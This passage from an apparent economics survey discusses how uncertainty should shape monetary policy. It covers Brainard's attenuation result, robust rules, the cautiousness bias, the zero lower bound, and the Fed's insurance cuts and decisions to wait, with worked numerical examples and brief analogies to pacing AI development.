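Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, looked for the source of the aggressiveness. They estimated how wrong the same two-equation model might be about its coefficients, its shocks and the data available to policymakers at the time. In many cases the most damaging errors were very slow-moving. In that model, output above its normal level produces very persistent increases in inflation, so a policymaker who fears the worst fights inflation hard before it can get out of control. When they considered only errors that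 play out over a business cycle, which they defined as 6 to 32 quarters, the robust rules became less aggressive, especially the worst-case rule.

Onatski and Williams considered it prudent to give the slow-moving errors less weight, because the model describes short-run fluctuations and is not designed to capture long-run behavior. That is a fair reason to distrust what this model implies about long-run dangers. It is a weaker reason to discount those errors if policymakers worry mainly about a slow process that feeds on itself, since they would need a better model of the long run and could not leave it out. Onatski and Williams also built an example in which a rule designed in the spirit of Hansen and Sargent withstands shocks of a stated size but becomes unstable after a small change in the model's coefficients.

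The loss in expected performance from this insurance may be acceptable. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across the four reduced expected performance only moderately. But a policymaker who averaged over the models would have chosen the same policy only by giving one of them most of the weight. John Taylor and John Williams, in a survey that Vansteenberghe quotes, warn that worst-case methods "can be very sensitive to outlier models."

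Considering more models can also favor restraint. *Monetary policy rules model uncertainty meets design limits* searches for rules that work well across many models and reduce volatility at the frequencies policymakers care about most. It recommends responding less strongly to inflation than the usual single-model approach does, and being more cautious still because of model uncertainty.

### When the public expects caution

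In March 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended the bank's restraint by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) quotes the remark and shows how such restraint can defeat itself. Brainard's calculation takes the gap as given, but inflation depends partly on what people expect it to be. If they expect the central bank to respond weakly, they will expect inflation to stay away from target.

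Their argument holds in a version of the running example. Suppose a shock will push inflation 4 points below target unless the central bank provides stimulus. Each unit of stimulus raises inflation by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Brainard's formula gives 3.2 units, which leaves inflation 0.8 points short on average. Now suppose firms and workers foresee this shortfall and lower their inflation expectations to match, and each point of lower expectations reduces actual inflation by a point. The gap before stimulus grows to 4.8 points, and the formula gives 3.84 units, which leaves inflation 0.96 points short on average. Expectations fall again, and the process settles when the gap before stimulus is 5 points, the bank applies 4 units and inflation is on average 1 point short, as everyone expected.

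The cautious bank ends up applying 4 units, the certainty-equivalent response to the original shock, just as a bank that ignored its doubts would. But people would expect the second bank to hit the target, and on average it would. The expected loss is 5 for the cautious bank and 4 for the second. If expectations had stayed at target, caution would have reduced the loss to 3.2.

Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. It arises because the bank takes expectations as given each time it makes a decision. A bank that could credibly commit in advance would often do better by promising to disregard its uncertainty. If the bank cannot make such a promise, they suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. But such a banker would react too strongly to unforeseen shocks. Expectations have no time to adjust to those shocks, so Brainard's result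 still holds for them.

How soon the bias appears depends on how people form expectations. If they take in news slowly, the bank can respond mildly at first but has to do more as expectations fall, until its response is as large as the one it had hoped to avoid. If people look ahead and react at once, the bank faces the larger gap from the start.

In these models, the bias can push the bank's own rate further than certainty equivalence would, but never the real interest rate, which is the bank's rate minus expected inflation. This is because when expected inflation falls by a point, the bank has to cut its rate by an extra point to keep the real rate unchanged. A cautious bank can therefore reach the zero lower bound in a downturn in which a bolder one would not. In other fields, too, the bias can arise only if people who expect a weak response act in ways that make the problem worse.

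### Acting more in order to learn

A larger action can also reveal the policy effect sooner. Suppose the effect is fixed but unknown, with equal chances of being 0.5 or 1.5, and the policymaker faces a gap of 4 this year and a new gap of 4 next year. Without learning anything, the policymaker would apply 3.2 units and expect a loss of 3.2 each year. If the first year's action reveals the effect, next year's loss falls to zero.

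Now suppose that other influences on the outcome hide the effect unless this year's action is at least 4 units. Raising the action from 3.2 to 4 increases this year's expected loss from 3.2 to 4 but reduces next year's by 3.2, so it is well worth doing. The policymaker would go as high as 4.8 units, more than certainty equivalence implies, if nothing less would reveal the effect. But if 3.2 units were enough to reveal it, the policymaker would have no reason to do more for the sake of learning.

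Volker Wieland studied this problem in 2000 for a central bank that has to learn both coefficients of a simple linear relation. According to Vansteenberghe, Wieland found that a bank that sets policy without planning to learn from the results can leave inflation persistently too high. The best policy "experiments with a tighter monetary policy" as soon as inflation rises.

Later research found that deliberate experiments had little benefit. Lars Svensson and Noah Williams found that the benefits of learning from whatever policy happens to reveal "may be substantial," but they called the additional benefits of changing policy in order to learn "modest or even insignificant." Experimentation usually made the best policy slightly more aggressive, but in one case made it less aggressive. Timothy Cogley and colleagues found that doubts about the model could strengthen or weaken the motive to experiment.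 A policymaker who distrusted both the candidate models and the odds assigned to them experimented little or not at all.

Knowledge gained this way may also go out of date. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* assumes that the bank never learns, partly because changes in the economy often offset what the bank learns from new data. If the policy effect in the example changed completely between the two years, an experiment that worsened results in the first year would bring no benefit in the second.

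### What decides the direction

Real policymakers are uncertain about many coefficients at once, and the adjustments these uncertainties call for partly cancel. When Shupp made every coefficient in the simulation uncertain, the use of both instruments fell by about 7 percent. Uncertainty about the policy effects outweighed uncertainty about the feedback, at least for the amounts of uncertainty that Shupp chose. The Australian paper concludes that when most of a model's coefficients are uncertain, theory alone cannot determine whether to respond more or less strongly, so policymakers have to work it out for the particular model and shock. The same applies to pacing AI, where both the feedback coefficient and the effect of a slowdown are uncertain.

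In small models, uncertainty often has little net effect on the best response. Vansteenberghe reports that Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin made every coefficient of one such model uncertain and found that the best response fell by only 2.5 percent. Rudebusch found a "quite modest" effect in a similar exercise. Sack, who found that uncertainty helps explain the Fed's gradualism, used a statistical model with far fewer restrictions. These results all depend on the model, and Rudebusch acknowledged that his conclusions would not hold if policymakers had a completely different model in mind.

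When a central bank is unsure of one indicator, it does best to respond less to that indicator and more strongly to those it trusts more. In a model of the euro area by Gert Peersman and Frank Smets, errors in measuring the output gap lowered the best weight on output from 1.58 to 1.41 and raised the weight on inflation from 1.53 to 1.65.

Whether uncertainty calls for a larger or smaller response also depends on what the calculation holds fixed. Brainard's basic formula covers a single period and a given gap, so it excludes feedback and changing expectations. Söderström's model includes feedback, but it draws the coefficients anew each period, so the bank has nothing to learn. The choice between averaging and worst-case planning, known as robust control, may matter less than these assumptions. Dupraz and colleagues cite Barlevy's argument that robust control produces aggressive policies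 mainly because of the problems economists have applied it to. It can also call for a weaker response, and averaging can call for a stronger one when persistence is uncertain.

How an economist writes down the feedback can change the answer. In 1979 Roger Craine found that uncertain feedback justifies a more aggressive policy even when the policymaker has only one target, whereas Söderström's model gives certainty equivalence in that case. Pinkwart traced the conflict to Söderström's decision to measure inflation as a deviation from its target. The uncertain coefficient then multiplies only the deviation and has no effect once inflation is on target. If the coefficient multiplies the whole inflation rate instead, even inflation at a 2 percent target creates uncertainty about next year. A central bank that cares only about inflation should then keep its interest rate somewhat higher than certainty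 equivalence implies. Pinkwart regards neither version as correct in general, because the answer depends on whether high persistence and upward surprises in inflation tend to occur together.

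## Why central banks act early near the zero lower bound

Most of the models discussed so far let the central bank set any interest rate it likes. Near the zero lower bound, the bank can still raise its rate by as much as it wants, but it can cut only until the rate reaches zero. A bank that has eased too much can therefore correct the mistake fairly easily at its next meeting, while one that has eased too little may be unable to correct it with rate cuts.

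In *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, written for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, Reinhart (2003) observed that discussions of monetary policy under uncertainty quickly turn to Brainard's result. But according to *Monetary Policy Strategies for Limiting the Consequences of the Zero Bound* (Reifschneider and Roberts, 2004), Reinhart also argued that a more aggressive policy can reduce the harm done by the zero lower bound.

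### A shock that later cuts cannot offset

Suppose the economy is on target today, but there is a 20 percent chance of a severe shock next year that would open a shortfall of 5 points. Rates are already low, so cuts made after the shock could offset only 2 of the 5. The bank can also ease now. Early easing of e units offsets another e points of the shortfall, because spending and inflation start from a higher level when the shock comes. But it overheats the economy a little this year, at a cost of e². If the shock never comes, the bank simply raises its rate again. Then

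expected loss = e² + 0.2(3 − e)²

The expected loss is smallest when 2e = 0.4(3 − e), which gives e = 0.5. It is then 1.5, compared with 1.8 if the bank waits. If later cuts had no limit, the bank could offset the whole shortfall after the shock, and the best e would be 0.

A bank that planned for the average shortfall of 1 point would miss this, because later cuts can offset 2 points and would appear to be enough. The table keeps the average shortfall at 1 point and changes only how concentrated the danger is.

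| Chance of the shock | Shortfall if it comes | Part that later cuts cannot offset | Best early easing | Expected loss if the bank waits | Expected loss at the best early easing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 0.73 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Certainty equivalence holds in the top two rows, where the bank never runs out of cuts, and fails in the others. Even in those other rows, the best insurance is modest. In the third row, the bank eases by half a unit against a possible uncovered shortfall of 3, lowering its expected loss by a sixth.

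### Saving cuts for later

Saving rate cuts for an emergency, as some people recommend when few are left, does not let a central bank set a lower rate once the emergency comes. Suppose the rate is 2 percent and a shock will hit in a year. The bank could cut to 1 percent now and to zero when the shock hits, or it could wait and cut from 2 percent to zero then. The rate after the shock is zero either way, but the bank that cuts early enters the slump after a year of cheaper credit.

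The case for saving rate cuts for a later shock is weak, because borrowers respond to how low the rate is and how long they expect it to stay there, and unused cuts don't make loans any cheaper. Monetary policy also works with a lag, so a cut made after the shock may take a year or more to have its main effect. The case for saving cuts is stronger when a cut works mainly by reassuring people in a panic, since a bank already at zero can't cut again to reassure them.

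### How much trouble the bound causes

Reaching a zero interest rate matters partly because the economy may not recover by itself. *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era* (Reifschneider and Williams, 1999) shows why with a small model in which spending depends on the real interest rate and inflation falls when output is below its trend. If prices are falling by 4 percent a year, a rate of zero is a real rate of 4 percent. The normal real rate in the model is 2½ percent, so borrowing is unusually expensive when the economy needs cheap credit. With the paper's coefficients, output that starts at its trend drops about half a percent below it in the following year. Prices then fall faster, which pushes the real rate up again. Once the economy is far enough into this spiral, only an outside stimulus such as a tax cut can stop it.

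To estimate how often the bound would bind, Reifschneider and Williams turned to FRB/US, the large model of the American economy that Fed staff use for forecasting. They drew random shocks to about 50 of its equations, similar in size to those of 1966 to 1995, and generated 12,000 quarters of artificial history at a time. People in the model understand the central bank's rule and believe the bank will keep to it. In most runs that was the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor:

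rate = 2.5 + inflation + ½(inflation − target) + ½(output gap)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The tests also included a stronger rule, with a weight of 1 on inflation's deviation from its target and 2 on the output gap. Whenever a rule gave a negative interest rate, the model set the rate at zero.

| Inflation target | Time at zero, Taylor rule | Average spell at zero, Taylor rule | Variability of output, Taylor rule | Time at zero, stronger rule | Variability of output, stronger rule |
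|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 6 quarters | 3.6 | 31% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 9% | 5 quarters | 3.2 | 24% | 2.1 |
| 2% | 5% | 4 quarters | 3.0 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 4% | under 1% | 2 quarters | 2.9 | 7% | 1.8 |

Output variability here is the standard deviation of the output gap, in percentage points. Under the Taylor rule, the zero lower bound does little harm when the inflation target is 2 percent or more. With a target of zero, the economy is in a deep recession, with output more than 6 percent below its trend, about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent at the higher targets. The variability of inflation hardly changes.

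The stronger rule is the best evidence in the study against saving rate cuts for later. With a 2 percent target, it takes the rate to zero more than three times as often as the Taylor rule does, yet output is much steadier. Reifschneider and Williams explain that the forceful response keeps the economy out of situations where falling prices become dangerous. The rule is an imperfect test of acting early, because it responds to slumps that have already begun. It also produces wider swings in interest rates, which are not counted as a drawback in the table.

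Taylor (1999), in *Comments on “Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era”*, did not criticize the simulations and thought they should reassure central banks with targets between 1 and 3 percent. Taylor also warned that very simple models can exaggerate the spiral because they leave out exchange rates, long-term interest rates and the automatic tax and spending changes that cushion a recession. Those features may explain why the larger model rarely entered the unstable region. But in that model, Reifschneider and Williams also assumed that the government would provide a rescue package whenever people expected the rate to stay near zero for seven years. This happened in the simulations about once a millennium with a 2 percent target and once a century with a target of zero.

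These results are less reassuring in hindsight. With a 2 percent target, the average spell at zero lasted four quarters in the simulations, but the Fed's spell after 2008 lasted seven years. Williams, in *Monetary Policy at the Zero Lower Bound*, later advised central banks not to assume that such episodes will be infrequent or short. The assumed real rate of 2½ percent may explain part of the difference. Reifschneider and Williams pointed out that a real rate one point lower has the same effect as an inflation target one point lower. With a real rate of 1½ percent and a 2 percent target, the economy would therefore spend 9 percent of the time at zero rather than 5 percent.

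### Promising low rates later

A central bank can also respond to the bound by promising to keep rates low after a slump. Reifschneider and Williams modified the Taylor rule so that the bank keeps a running total of how far the bound has held its rate above the level the rule prescribes. After the slump, the bank makes up for the difference by keeping its rate below the rule's usual level. Investors who expect this accept lower yields on long-term bonds during the slump, which supports spending. With an inflation target of zero, the modified rule reduced the variability of output from 3.6 to 3.0, almost as low as the ordinary rule achieves with a target of 4 percent.

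Reifschneider and Williams suggested that a central bank cut early when it expects its rate to reach zero soon. They illustrated this with a slump in which the Taylor rule would lower the rate from 2 percent to −2 percent and bring it back to 2 percent after five years. If the bank cuts ahead of the rule and raises its rate more slowly afterward, two-year bond yields reach zero a year sooner. Reifschneider and Williams expected early cuts to help but did not simulate them, because the promise to raise rates slowly had already removed nearly all the harm on its own.

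So early cuts would add little if people fully believed the promise, but Taylor doubted that they would. The promise helps during the slump, but once the economy has recovered, the bank will be tempted to raise its rate at the normal time. A bank can build a reputation for keeping promises in situations that recur often, but rates rarely fall to zero. The benefit also depends on people looking ahead and working out what the rule implies, so it may disappear if they judge mainly by past experience.

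Reifschneider and Roberts used the same Fed model to simulate a fall in consumer spending large enough to hold the rate at zero for four years under a version of the Taylor rule. The bound deepened the fall in output from about 3½ percent to almost 5 percent, and the make-up promise removed most of that extra loss. When the bank gave in to the temptation, and began raising its rate two quarters early and returned to the ordinary rule a year and a half early, much of the benefit vanished because people in the model anticipated the change.

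Reifschneider and Roberts also tested early cuts. These helped very little against this one shock, since even the ordinary rule brought the rate to zero within three quarters. But in simulations with many random shocks, a standing policy of moving quickly to zero whenever demand weakened made spells at the bound less frequent and less severe. Early action therefore helps most when it comes before the large shock, as in the worked example. A standing policy of responding forcefully also has an advantage over a promise, because people can watch the bank follow it in ordinary times.

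### Waiting before the first rise

A central bank faces the same asymmetry when leaving the bound. In March 2015, most members of the Fed's rate-setting committee expected unemployment to return to normal by the end of the year and inflation to rise gradually to 2 percent. If the Fed raised its rate and the economy then weakened, it could end up back at zero with no room to cut, but if it waited and inflation rose faster than expected, it could still raise the rate. Securities dealers surveyed by the New York Fed that January saw a 20 percent chance that the rate would return to zero within two years of the first rise.

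In *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, Evans, Fisher and two Chicago Fed colleagues (2015) used this asymmetry to argue for delaying the first interest rate rise. They showed two ways in which the risk of hitting the bound in the future calls for lower rates today.

One reason to act early is the expectations channel, which works through people who look ahead. The natural rate is the interest rate that would keep output at its normal level and inflation on target. Suppose next year's natural rate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent. The bank can match either, so the uncertainty does no harm. Now suppose it is equally likely to be −1 or 5 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but the bank can match only the 5. People therefore face an even chance of a slump that the bank can't fully prevent, with no equally likely boom to balance it. Households that expect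 lower incomes spend less now, and firms that expect weaker prices charge less now. Lower expected inflation also raises the real interest rate. To offset these effects, the bank has to set a lower rate today than it otherwise would, even if the slump never comes.

In this model, only the outcomes that would take the bank to the bound affect today's decision. Whether the natural rate in the good outcome is 5 percent or 8 percent doesn't matter, because the bank can set its rate to match either. Evans and colleagues prove that widening the range of possible natural rates around the same average can only lower the best rate today.

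The other way, the buffer stock channel, works even if no one looks ahead. High output and inflation this year tend to carry over into next year. If the bank keeps both slightly high now, the economy will be in a better position when a bad shock hits next year, and the shock will be less likely to push the interest rate to zero. The early easing in the worked example has the same effect. In this model, uncertainty about how much spare capacity the economy has also favors easier policy.

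Evans and colleagues then simulated the Fed's choice from early 2015. The natural rate began at −0.5 percent and was expected to climb to 1.75 percent over six years, with random movements that had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Across 50,000 simulated paths, they compared the best policy with the Taylor rule and with a "naive" policy, under which the bank acts at each date as if no more shocks will occur.

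| Model | Policy | Median quarter of the first rise | Median inflation at the first rise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People look ahead | Best policy | 3 | 1.8% | 0.02 |
| People look ahead | Naive policy | 1 | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| People look ahead | Taylor rule | 1 | 0.4% | 0.16 |
| Economy has momentum | Best policy | 10 | 2.0% | 0.27 |
| Economy has momentum | Naive policy | 7 | 1.8% | 0.28 |
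| Economy has momentum | Taylor rule | 1 | 1.2% | 0.60 |

Allowing for the danger of hitting the zero lower bound delays the first interest rate rise by two quarters in one model and three in the other, but the benefit depends heavily on how much people's expectations matter. In the model where people look ahead, the best policy has only a third of the expected loss of the naive one. In the model where the economy depends mainly on its own past, the improvement is marginal, because bringing inflation back to target sooner means letting output overshoot.

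After a late start, the best policy raises the rate faster than the naive one does once the danger of returning to zero has faded. In one simulation with the momentum model, a burst of inflation arrived before the planned first rise. The bank brought the rise forward, and inflation increased only mildly. The argument depends on the bank being able to change course like this, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their models count no harm from raising rates quickly. In practice, fast increases can unsettle financial markets, although the Fed did raise its rate by 3 percentage points in the year to February 1995.

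### Risks that policy can change

Even a large danger justifies early action only if acting early makes it less likely or less harmful. Suppose early easing in the worked example did nothing to reduce next year's uncovered shortfall of 3. The expected loss would be e² + 0.2 × 9, which is smallest when e is 0. That would still be true if the shock caused ten times the loss, because easing would add e² without reducing the expected loss from the shock.

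Now suppose that easing cannot reduce the damage but makes the shock less likely, with each unit lowering the chance by 5 percentage points. The expected loss becomes

e² + 9(0.2 − 0.05e)

and the best e is 0.225. If the shock were ten times as costly, the best e would be ten times as large. The size of a possible disaster affects the size of the early action only if the action changes the odds or the damage.

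A policymaker who can only forecast a risk should still include it in the average forecast, as certainty equivalence requires. Under a squared loss, the policymaker should make no further adjustment. Evans and colleagues give an example in which even this adjustment disappears. In their forward-looking model, the chance of a burst of inflation next year does not affect today's interest rate, because today's policy cannot affect that burst. A policymaker who considers a miss on one side worse than an equal miss on the other has a separate reason to lean away from the worse side.

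By this test, only the buffer stock channel provides insurance in the strict sense. In the expectations channel, the bank's rate today has no effect on whether a slump comes next year or how deep it is. The bank eases because the fear of a slump is already depressing output and inflation, so it responds to its average forecast, although that average depends on the whole range of possible shocks. In the buffer stock channel, the bank's choice today changes both the chance of hitting zero and the damage. Kohn (2007), then vice chair of the Fed, explained the Fed's aggressive stance against deflation in 2003 the same way, saying it would help by "reducing the odds" of meeting the bound after another bad shock.

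The evidence for strict insurance is weaker than the headline results suggest. In the simulations by Evans and colleagues, the large gain comes from offsetting the effect of expectations, while the buffer alone added very little. Reifschneider and Roberts did find important benefits from quick easing against repeated shocks, but reported them only briefly. Similarly, a small chance of enormous harm from AI would not by itself justify an early slowdown. The slowdown would also have to make that harm less likely or less severe.

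### What weakens the case

If a central bank had another tool that worked as well as rate cuts, the bound would not matter. Asset purchases, such as the Fed's buying of longer-term securities, are the main candidate. Williams found consistent evidence in academic studies that these purchases have "sizeable effects" on long-term interest rates, but great uncertainty about how large those effects are and how the purchases affect the wider economy.

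Brainard's result applies to this uncertainty. Suppose that after the severe shock the bank can use asset purchases to address any remaining shortfall, and that their effect has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The bank would then close half the remaining gap on average and halve its expected loss. The best early easing falls from 0.5 to 0.27. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it falls to 0.12, and with no uncertainty it falls to zero. Asset purchases with uncertain effects therefore reduce the need for early easing but don't eliminate it. Evans and colleagues make the same connection and quote Ben Bernanke's 2012 remark that the "hurdle" for nontraditional tools should be higher than for traditional ones.

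Evans and colleagues list four common worries about the possible costs of asset purchases: higher inflation, difficulty raising rates later, badly allocated credit that makes the financial system fragile, and losses on the central bank's bonds that could undermine its independence. They add that new tools and closer supervision reduce these costs, and that inflation had stayed low. Some of the benefits of asset purchases may also shrink with repeated use. The case for holding something in reserve is therefore stronger for asset purchases than for rate cuts.

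Government spending and tax cuts can also replace monetary stimulus, but Reifschneider and Williams doubted that legislators would act quickly enough to make up for all the stimulus the bound prevents. The more a central bank can rely on fiscal stimulus, the less it needs to ease in advance.

Negative interest rates lower the bound but do not remove it. Several central banks, including the European Central Bank, have set rates slightly below zero. In the worked example, if that extra room let later cuts offset 3 points of the shortfall instead of 2, the best early easing would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

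The best amount of early easing is sensitive to the harm that easing itself does. If that harm were 4e² instead of e², the best amount would be only 0.14. Low rates may also encourage risky lending, which could make a severe shock more likely. If each unit of easing raised the chance of the shock by more than about 13 percentage points, the added danger would outweigh the protection, and the bank should not ease early at all.

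## What central banks have done: insurance cuts and waiting

Easing early makes sense when it makes a future slump less likely or less damaging. Fed officials have often argued this way among themselves. Readers can check this in the nearly verbatim transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting meetings, which the Fed publishes after five years and which go back to 1976.

### How often the Fed acts for insurance

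Hansen, Cieślak and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts for *Policymakers' Uncertainty*, which they presented in March 2026. They first gave the model each committee member's remarks on the economy from 299 meetings between October 1982 and December 2019. The model classified the member's view of the risks to inflation and growth as upside, downside, balanced or not discussed, and had to support each answer with direct quotations.

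These views mattered somewhat for policy. For a given staff forecast, the Fed set higher rates when more members saw upside risks to inflation and lower rates when more saw downside risks to growth. The forecasts alone explained 39 percent of the variation in policy changes, and adding members' views of the risks raised this to 43 percent. Between 2012 and 2019, members who saw upside rather than downside risks to inflation wanted rates about 0.2 percentage points higher a year ahead, after allowing for their own forecasts.

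Certainty equivalence also calls for responding to lopsided risks, so such a response is not necessarily insurance. Hansen and colleagues looked separately for insurance, which they define as acting to change the odds. They gave the model the part of each meeting in which members argue for a decision, this time for October 1982 to December 2008. A meeting counted only if members who supported the decision explicitly argued for hedging against an uncertain future risk, even one that was not the most likely outcome, and this argument directly motivated the choice. By this test, insurance reasoning motivated policy at 95 of 206 meetings, or 46 percent.

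They then compared these meetings with the surprises in the Fed's decisions, meaning the part of each rate change that the staff's forecasts and the wording of the staff's reports do not predict. If the committee responded only to its average forecast, these surprises should be small. Insurance reasoning was most common when the surprises were large, in either direction.

| Decision compared with what staff material predicts | Meetings | Share with insurance reasoning |
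|---|---|---|
| Much lower rate | 24 | 96% |
| Lower | 27 | 52% |
| Slightly lower | 34 | 21% |
| About as predicted | 30 | 27% |
| Slightly higher | 35 | 29% |
| Higher | 41 | 49% |
| Much higher rate | 18 | 78% |

(The groups add up to 209 meetings rather than 206, so the shares may be slightly off.)

At the insurance meetings, rates were also higher than predicted when more members saw upside risks and lower when more saw downside risks. At the other meetings, members' views of risk had no such effect. Allowing for this difference raised the explained share of the surprises from 8 to 28 percent.

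Fed officials often talk about insurance when they make unusual moves, but it is harder to say whether the wish for insurance causes those moves. A member who supports an unusually large cut needs a justification other than the staff forecast, and an unlikely danger is an obvious one. The test also does not require members to believe that their action will make the danger less likely, so some of the 95 meetings may show only ordinary averaging over possible outcomes.

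The model also makes mistakes. From late 2007, members stated in a survey how they weighed the risks around their forecasts. The model's classifications matched their answers 95 percent of the time when they reported downside risks to growth, but only 29 percent of the time when they reported balanced risks, which it usually classified as downside. In another task, identifying members who voiced disagreement with a rate decision, the model matched a human reader about 94 percent of the time. Hansen and colleagues show no such comparison for insurance reasoning.

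Other ways of measuring this give different answers. An earlier version of the study, by Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues (2023), found that policymakers' uncertainty about growth had no effect on their decisions. Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, described an older count in a speech, *On Risk and Credibility in Monetary Policy* (2019). He and three colleagues had read the minutes of 128 meetings between 1993 and 2008 and found clear references to risk management at about a third of them. In about a quarter of those cases, the concern led to tighter policy.

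Fed officials do not seem to have special knowledge of coming trouble when they invoke insurance. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) used their own definition of insurance reasoning to code the meeting minutes, then tested whether such reasoning helped predict economic growth over the next four quarters. Insurance reasoning added nothing to a forecast based on 123 public data series, while disagreement that members voiced but did not express in their votes improved the forecast by about 4 percent. The insurance may still have worked, since successful insurance would prevent the slump that the forecast was supposed to detect.

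### Acting before the danger arrives

The Fed's rate rises of 1994 were insurance against inflation. *Risk Management in Monetary Policy* (Cieslak, Hansen and Pang, 2026), a history of the Fed's reasoning, describes the debate using the transcripts. In February 1994 the economy was strong but showed only early signs of price pressure. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed a quarter-point rise, and nine members argued for more. One member said in March that the Fed should "ease off the accelerator to avoid having to slam on the brakes" later. In July, Greenspan explained why he leaned toward tightening whatever the forecast: if the Fed raised rates too far, it could reverse course, and he considered the damage "containable and reversible." The Fed raised its rate by 2½ points that year.

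Inflation stayed low. In the speech *Challenges for Monetary Policy*, Fed chair Powell (2019) noted that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, had remained between 0.9 and 2.5 percent since 1993. When growth slowed in 1995, the Fed cut rates again over a few months, and the expansion continued. Nobody can know what inflation would have done if the Fed had waited in 1994. The same problem affects every episode that follows, because when a danger does not arrive, the policy may have prevented it or it may never have been coming.

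In 1998 the Fed faced the danger of a financial crisis. Russia defaulted on its debt in August, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed soon after. The American economy was still growing, but banks and investors might have stopped lending. At the Fed's September meeting, Governor Laurence Meyer spoke of a bad draw from an "unpleasantly fat tail" of possible outcomes. The Fed cut its rate by three quarters of a point within two months and described the first cut as "added insurance" against a further worsening in financial conditions. Growth was firm by early 1999, and by May 2000 the Fed had raised rates by 1¾ points.

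Powell saw "no discernible inflation cost" from the insurance cuts of 1995 and 1998. But the boom in technology shares continued until 2000, and its collapse helped to bring on a recession. If the 1998 cuts encouraged the boom, they did harm that inflation figures don't measure.

In the early 2000s the Bank of Japan began an aggressive expansion but pulled back before growth and inflation had recovered. Evans thought this might have damaged the bank's credibility and made similar policies less effective when the bank tried them again a decade later. Other features of the Japanese economy may explain why the later policies achieved less. But if Evans was right, a central bank that acts early near the zero lower bound also has to persist, particularly when its policy works through promises about the future.

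By June 2003 the Fed had cut its policy rate to 1 percent and feared that inflation would fall too far. Bernanke told the Fed's policy committee in May that inflation one point below the forecast "would be much more costly" than inflation one point above it. In August the committee added that it could keep policy easy "for a considerable period." Bernanke observed that the committee's words had lately moved markets far more than its decisions. Deflation did not come, and core inflation never fell below 0.9 percent.

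Critics charge that this insurance helped to cause a worse disaster. Hetzel (2021), in *The Recovery from the Great Recession*, mentions the common view that low rates in 2003 and 2004 encouraged excessive risk-taking and a housing bubble. The charge is plausible because the Fed's rate was below inflation in those years. The bubble's collapse led to the 2008 financial crisis. But most of the easing since 2001 responded to a recession that had already happened, so to blame the insurance, critics would have to show that the last cuts and the promise to keep rates low were decisive. Weak regulation is a rival explanation. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that it had been unwise to push for deregulating new financial products such as credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default.

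If the charge is right, the Fed reduced the risk of deflation by increasing the risk of a credit crisis. Economists still disagree about whether central banks should consider this risk when setting interest rates. Cieslak and colleagues cite Lars Svensson's 2017 conclusion that raising rates to restrain credit booms does more harm than good, as well as models in which the central bank's own policy affects the risk of a crisis.

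After 2008 the Fed sometimes delayed raising rates as a form of insurance. When it made its first rise in December 2015, the typical committee member expected four more quarter-point rises in 2016. Early that year, growth abroad looked weak and credit became harder to get. The committee cited the asymmetry near the zero lower bound and held off until December 2016. This is the clearest case in the record of a committee acting on that asymmetry, but growth was also weaker than members had expected, which alone could have led them to wait.

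The Fed cut interest rates in 2019 while the economy was doing well. Since early 2018 unemployment had been near its lowest in half a century, but growth abroad was slowing, trade policy was uncertain, and inflation had slipped below 2 percent. In May, Evans favored patience because he thought the downside risks had eased since the winter, though they still exceeded the upside risks. In July the Fed made the first of three quarter-point cuts. Whether the cuts prevented a downturn is unusually hard to judge, because the pandemic caused a recession in early 2020 that was unrelated to the dangers the Fed had in mind.

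The Fed cut its rate again in September 2025, by a quarter of a point, as insurance against a weakening labor market, but this time inflation was already above target. By March 2026, with war in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the research service MNI (2026) judged that it was "no time for pre-emptive action" through further cuts. A year after the September cut, when the Fed went back to raising its rate, unemployment was slightly lower and hiring was stronger, so the cut may have helped, but prices were still rising too fast. The energy shock does not show that the cut was wrong, since it came later. But the cut was riskier than those of 1998 and 2019 because inflation had less room to rise before it became a serious problem, and officials could see this when they made the decision.

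### Two decisions to wait

In mid-1996 the usual indicators pointed to a rate rise. Unemployment was below the level that officials thought the economy could sustain, and many forecasts showed growth above its long-run potential. Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, recounts that Greenspan resisted because he suspected new technology had raised productivity, so that the economy could grow faster without causing inflation. Powell sums up the resulting strategy as "Let's wait one more meeting," with tightening to start if clearer signs of inflation appeared. From mid-1996 to late 1998 the Fed raised its rate only once, by a quarter of a point. Fed policymakers kept expecting inflation to pick up, but core inflation fell from 1.8 to 1.3 percent over two years.

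Greenspan was right about the economy, which later estimates show still had spare capacity in 1996 and early 1997. Productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the early 1990s to between 2.5 and 3 percent from 1996 to 2004, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy*. China's integration into world trade, which was not part of Greenspan's hunch about technology, also helped hold down goods prices.

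The Fed signaled its leanings while it waited. At most meetings between 1996 and 1999, the committee adopted a "tilt" toward tightening, a sentence in the instructions to its trading desk indicating that its next move was more likely to be a rate increase than a cut. Investors learned of the tilt from speeches and from minutes published after the next meeting. Cieslak and colleagues report that the term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds, fell by about 0.9 percentage points between July 1996 and September 1998. They suggest that without the tilts, holding rates steady would have pushed this premium up. The timing fits, but many other things affected bond yields in those years.

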